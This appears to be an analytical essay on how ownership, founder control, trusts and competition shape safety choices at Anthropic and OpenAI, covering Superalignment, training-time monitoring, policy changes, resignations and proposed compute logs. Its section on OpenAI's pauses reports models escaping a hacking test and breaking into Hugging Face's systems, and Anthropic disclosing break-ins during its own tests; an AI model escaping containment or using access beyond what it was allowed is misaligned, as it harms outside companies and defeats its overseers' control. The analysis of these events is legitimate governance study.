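Anthropic's founders will keep control even if they sell or give away most of their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this power ends only after the number of founders in that company has stayed below three for 90 days.

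Such control should lengthen horizons somewhat. Nobody can take over Anthropic against the founders' wishes, which removes one source of pressure in Stein's model. But the founders still have reasons to care about the share price, including the need to pay staff in shares. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

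Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps, because the most promising companies can most easily get investors to accept such control. Three years of returns are also a very poor measure of safeguards against rare failures.

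Public shareholders lose a check on the founders, but this may not matter much to outsiders, because shareholders who care only about money have no reason to pay to protect outsiders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, is the more important check for outsiders. Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service, so they gain no money from an early launch.

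The trust had five seats in October 2026, one of them empty, and its members included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They have to act through the directors they choose and, like owners, face a moral hazard problem because they may not know how much care managers are taking.

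Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on certain matters through a special class of shares, and many will have ordinary shares to sell over the coming year. They may care a great deal about safety, but unlike the trustees, they would also gain from a high share price.

OpenAI and Alphabet divide control differently.

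| Company | Who controls shareholder votes | Who chooses the board | Whether they own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven founders | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders effectively choose the rest | The founders do, the trustees do not |
| OpenAI, after its restructuring in October 2025 | No single shareholder; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation had about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27% | The Foundation | Yes |
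| Alphabet | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Shareholders, so in effect the founders | Yes |

The OpenAI Foundation can spend its wealth only on its charitable mission, but it still becomes richer when OpenAI's value rises. Alphabet's founders control the company, and it has no body comparable to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

OpenAI's history suggests that legal power over a board may not be enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him held no shares in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A sale of staff shares was pending at the time, so employees had a lot of money at stake, though many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. Anthropic's trustees could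 face the same threat of mass resignations if they tried to stop a launch.

Founder control protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient investors, but it does not make them bear the consequences of harm to outsiders. How much they protect outsiders depends largely on their own views and on a trust that has not yet had to overrule them publicly.

### Two safety programmes at OpenAI

AI companies do not publish comparable figures for the staff, computing power or money they devote to safety. The best-known exception is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a programme called Superalignment. The programme was meant to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people.

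The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it did not cover computing power bought later. If OpenAI used ten times as much computing power over the four years as it had at the time of the pledge, the programme's share would have been 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and said the company had put safety behind its products. According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), OpenAI disputed this.

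In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra computing power needed to monitor models during training and testing, relative to the computing power used to run them. If the monitored models accounted for a quarter of everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would add about 5% to the total, but OpenAI did not disclose the proportion. The company said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

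Comparing the two programmes is close to comparing safeguards against early and late failures. Superalignment was meant to protect against systems that did not yet exist, and it lost its resources. The monitoring system, which looks for unauthorised access and data theft as they happen and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, got the resources it needed. A company focused on the short term would make the same choice.

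But the two programmes differ in other ways. OpenAI built up its monitoring after its models had broken into another company's systems, so it may have been responding to experience. Superalignment was competing with ChatGPT for computing power while OpenAI raced to win customers, and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the vote to dismiss Altman. The failure Superalignment was meant to prevent would also have harmed many more outsiders. Competition probably explains the broken pledge at least as well as short horizons do, and two programmes three years apart are not enough to separate the causes.

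Independent ratings show a similar difference. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, an expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The three scored roughly C for present harms, but no company scored above D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Preventing a future catastrophe is also much harder, and the victims would be different, so the marks do not isolate the effect of delay. They measure policies and published plans rather than spending.

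Job advertisements are an even weaker guide. Fortune reported that Anthropic had more than 500 open posts in August 2026, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. Some of the research posts may have been for safety work, and security staff may spend their time protecting the company's own secrets.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it could keep its safeguards strong enough for them. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to keep that promise regardless of what rivals did. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that the company changed the policy because of competitive pressure and because it needed flexibility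 to remain viable.

Kaplan may be sincere in blaming rivals, but a manager who wanted to launch before the next share sale would have given the same explanation. The founders' large stakes make a short-term motive less likely here, since a founder who expected to hold billions of dollars in shares for years had little to gain from weakening the company for a quick profit.

Honest disagreement about the size of the risk does not explain the change well either. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Most people who thought a product was that dangerous would not build it, unless they expected someone else to build it anyway or thought their own version would be safer. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that it is better for a careful company to lead the field. This is the logic of the race models, in which one company's restraint achieves little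 if its rivals keep going.

Anthropic repeated the condition in its prospectus eight months later. Mowshowitz reads the document as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it, but otherwise to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Competition best explains the weaker promise, but it also matters that others would bear some of the harm from a catastrophe. If Anthropic had expected to bear all of it, it would probably have kept the stronger promise whatever its rivals did.

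### Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), so he had no obvious financial motive. Coxon blamed the AI race, saying that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

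Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at above 10%. The two seem to agree that the danger is serious, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They appear to disagree about whether a worried researcher can do more good inside the company or outside it.

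David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. A broken culture could result from competition, short time horizons or something else, so his resignation is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

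Resignations are weak evidence about a whole company, because people who are content to stay rarely make the news. However, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former Anthropic employees and two other people who know the company said it had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to make AI companies compete on safety.

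Pay may also affect who stays. Researchers who would lose unvested shares by leaving have a reason to keep quiet, and if the most worried leave anyway, their replacements may be less likely to object. In that case, deferring pay would keep managers exposed to later failures but drive out some of the people best placed to notice them early.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during such a model's development, whether or not the company planned to release it.

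OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved risky work into more secure systems. It said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure.

OpenAI's pause is more impressive because it came when the company was under commercial pressure. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that investors were unhappy with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7bn, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5bn. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3bn to $12.3bn. The company slowed down anyway, which shows that competition and investors' impatience do not always decide the matter.

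But the pause is weaker evidence of a long horizon than it looks. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Much of the commercial cost would therefore come later, when a manager with a short horizon would mind it less. The pause also followed a failure that had already embarrassed the company, so it does not show that OpenAI would have acted before one.

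Outsiders also have to take the explanation largely on trust. Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a company could blame safety for a training run that was going badly. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't settle whether that happened, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. But they had a written rule to add safeguards, and they said publicly that they had followed it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that they also paused further work in September after another escape. The rule probably made it easier to slow down, because nobody had to argue from scratch that Astra deserved special treatment.

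Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin, although the month before it had disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests. It may have judged the risk differently, already had better safeguards, or seen a chance to extend its lead. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how each company's systems were protected.

### Proposals for shared limits

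By autumn, the companies were calling for limits that would apply to everyone. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported joint action by the leading developers, together with government measures to change their incentives. In October, Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

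Leaders' responses to these proposals could help show whether they hurry because of competition or because of short horizons. Leaders who hurry only because of rivals should welcome a limit that binds every company, but those who hurry because the reward may arrive too late should resist it, since it would delay every company's next launch. By this reasoning, the companies' support for shared limits suggests that competition is the main problem.

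A company gives up little by supporting limits on AI before there is an agreement to sign. The Next Web reported that on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic within a week that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The objection may be right, but a company that wanted delay could keep finding fault with each proposed measure. A company would give clearer evidence of its support by accepting outside checks and a penalty for breaking the limit.

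Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring how companies use their computing power. Each company would log the hours its chips spent on every job and publish totals for work such as improving models, serving customers and monitoring. In their illustration, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 66% without a slowdown to 20% with one. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

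Such logs would also let researchers compare work on fast and slow failures. Companies would need to log work on failures that appear within days separately from work on those that may take years, and record when they postponed either. Researchers could then check whether work on the slower failures shrinks before staff become free to sell shares, when a rival releases a model, or after a year without an accident.
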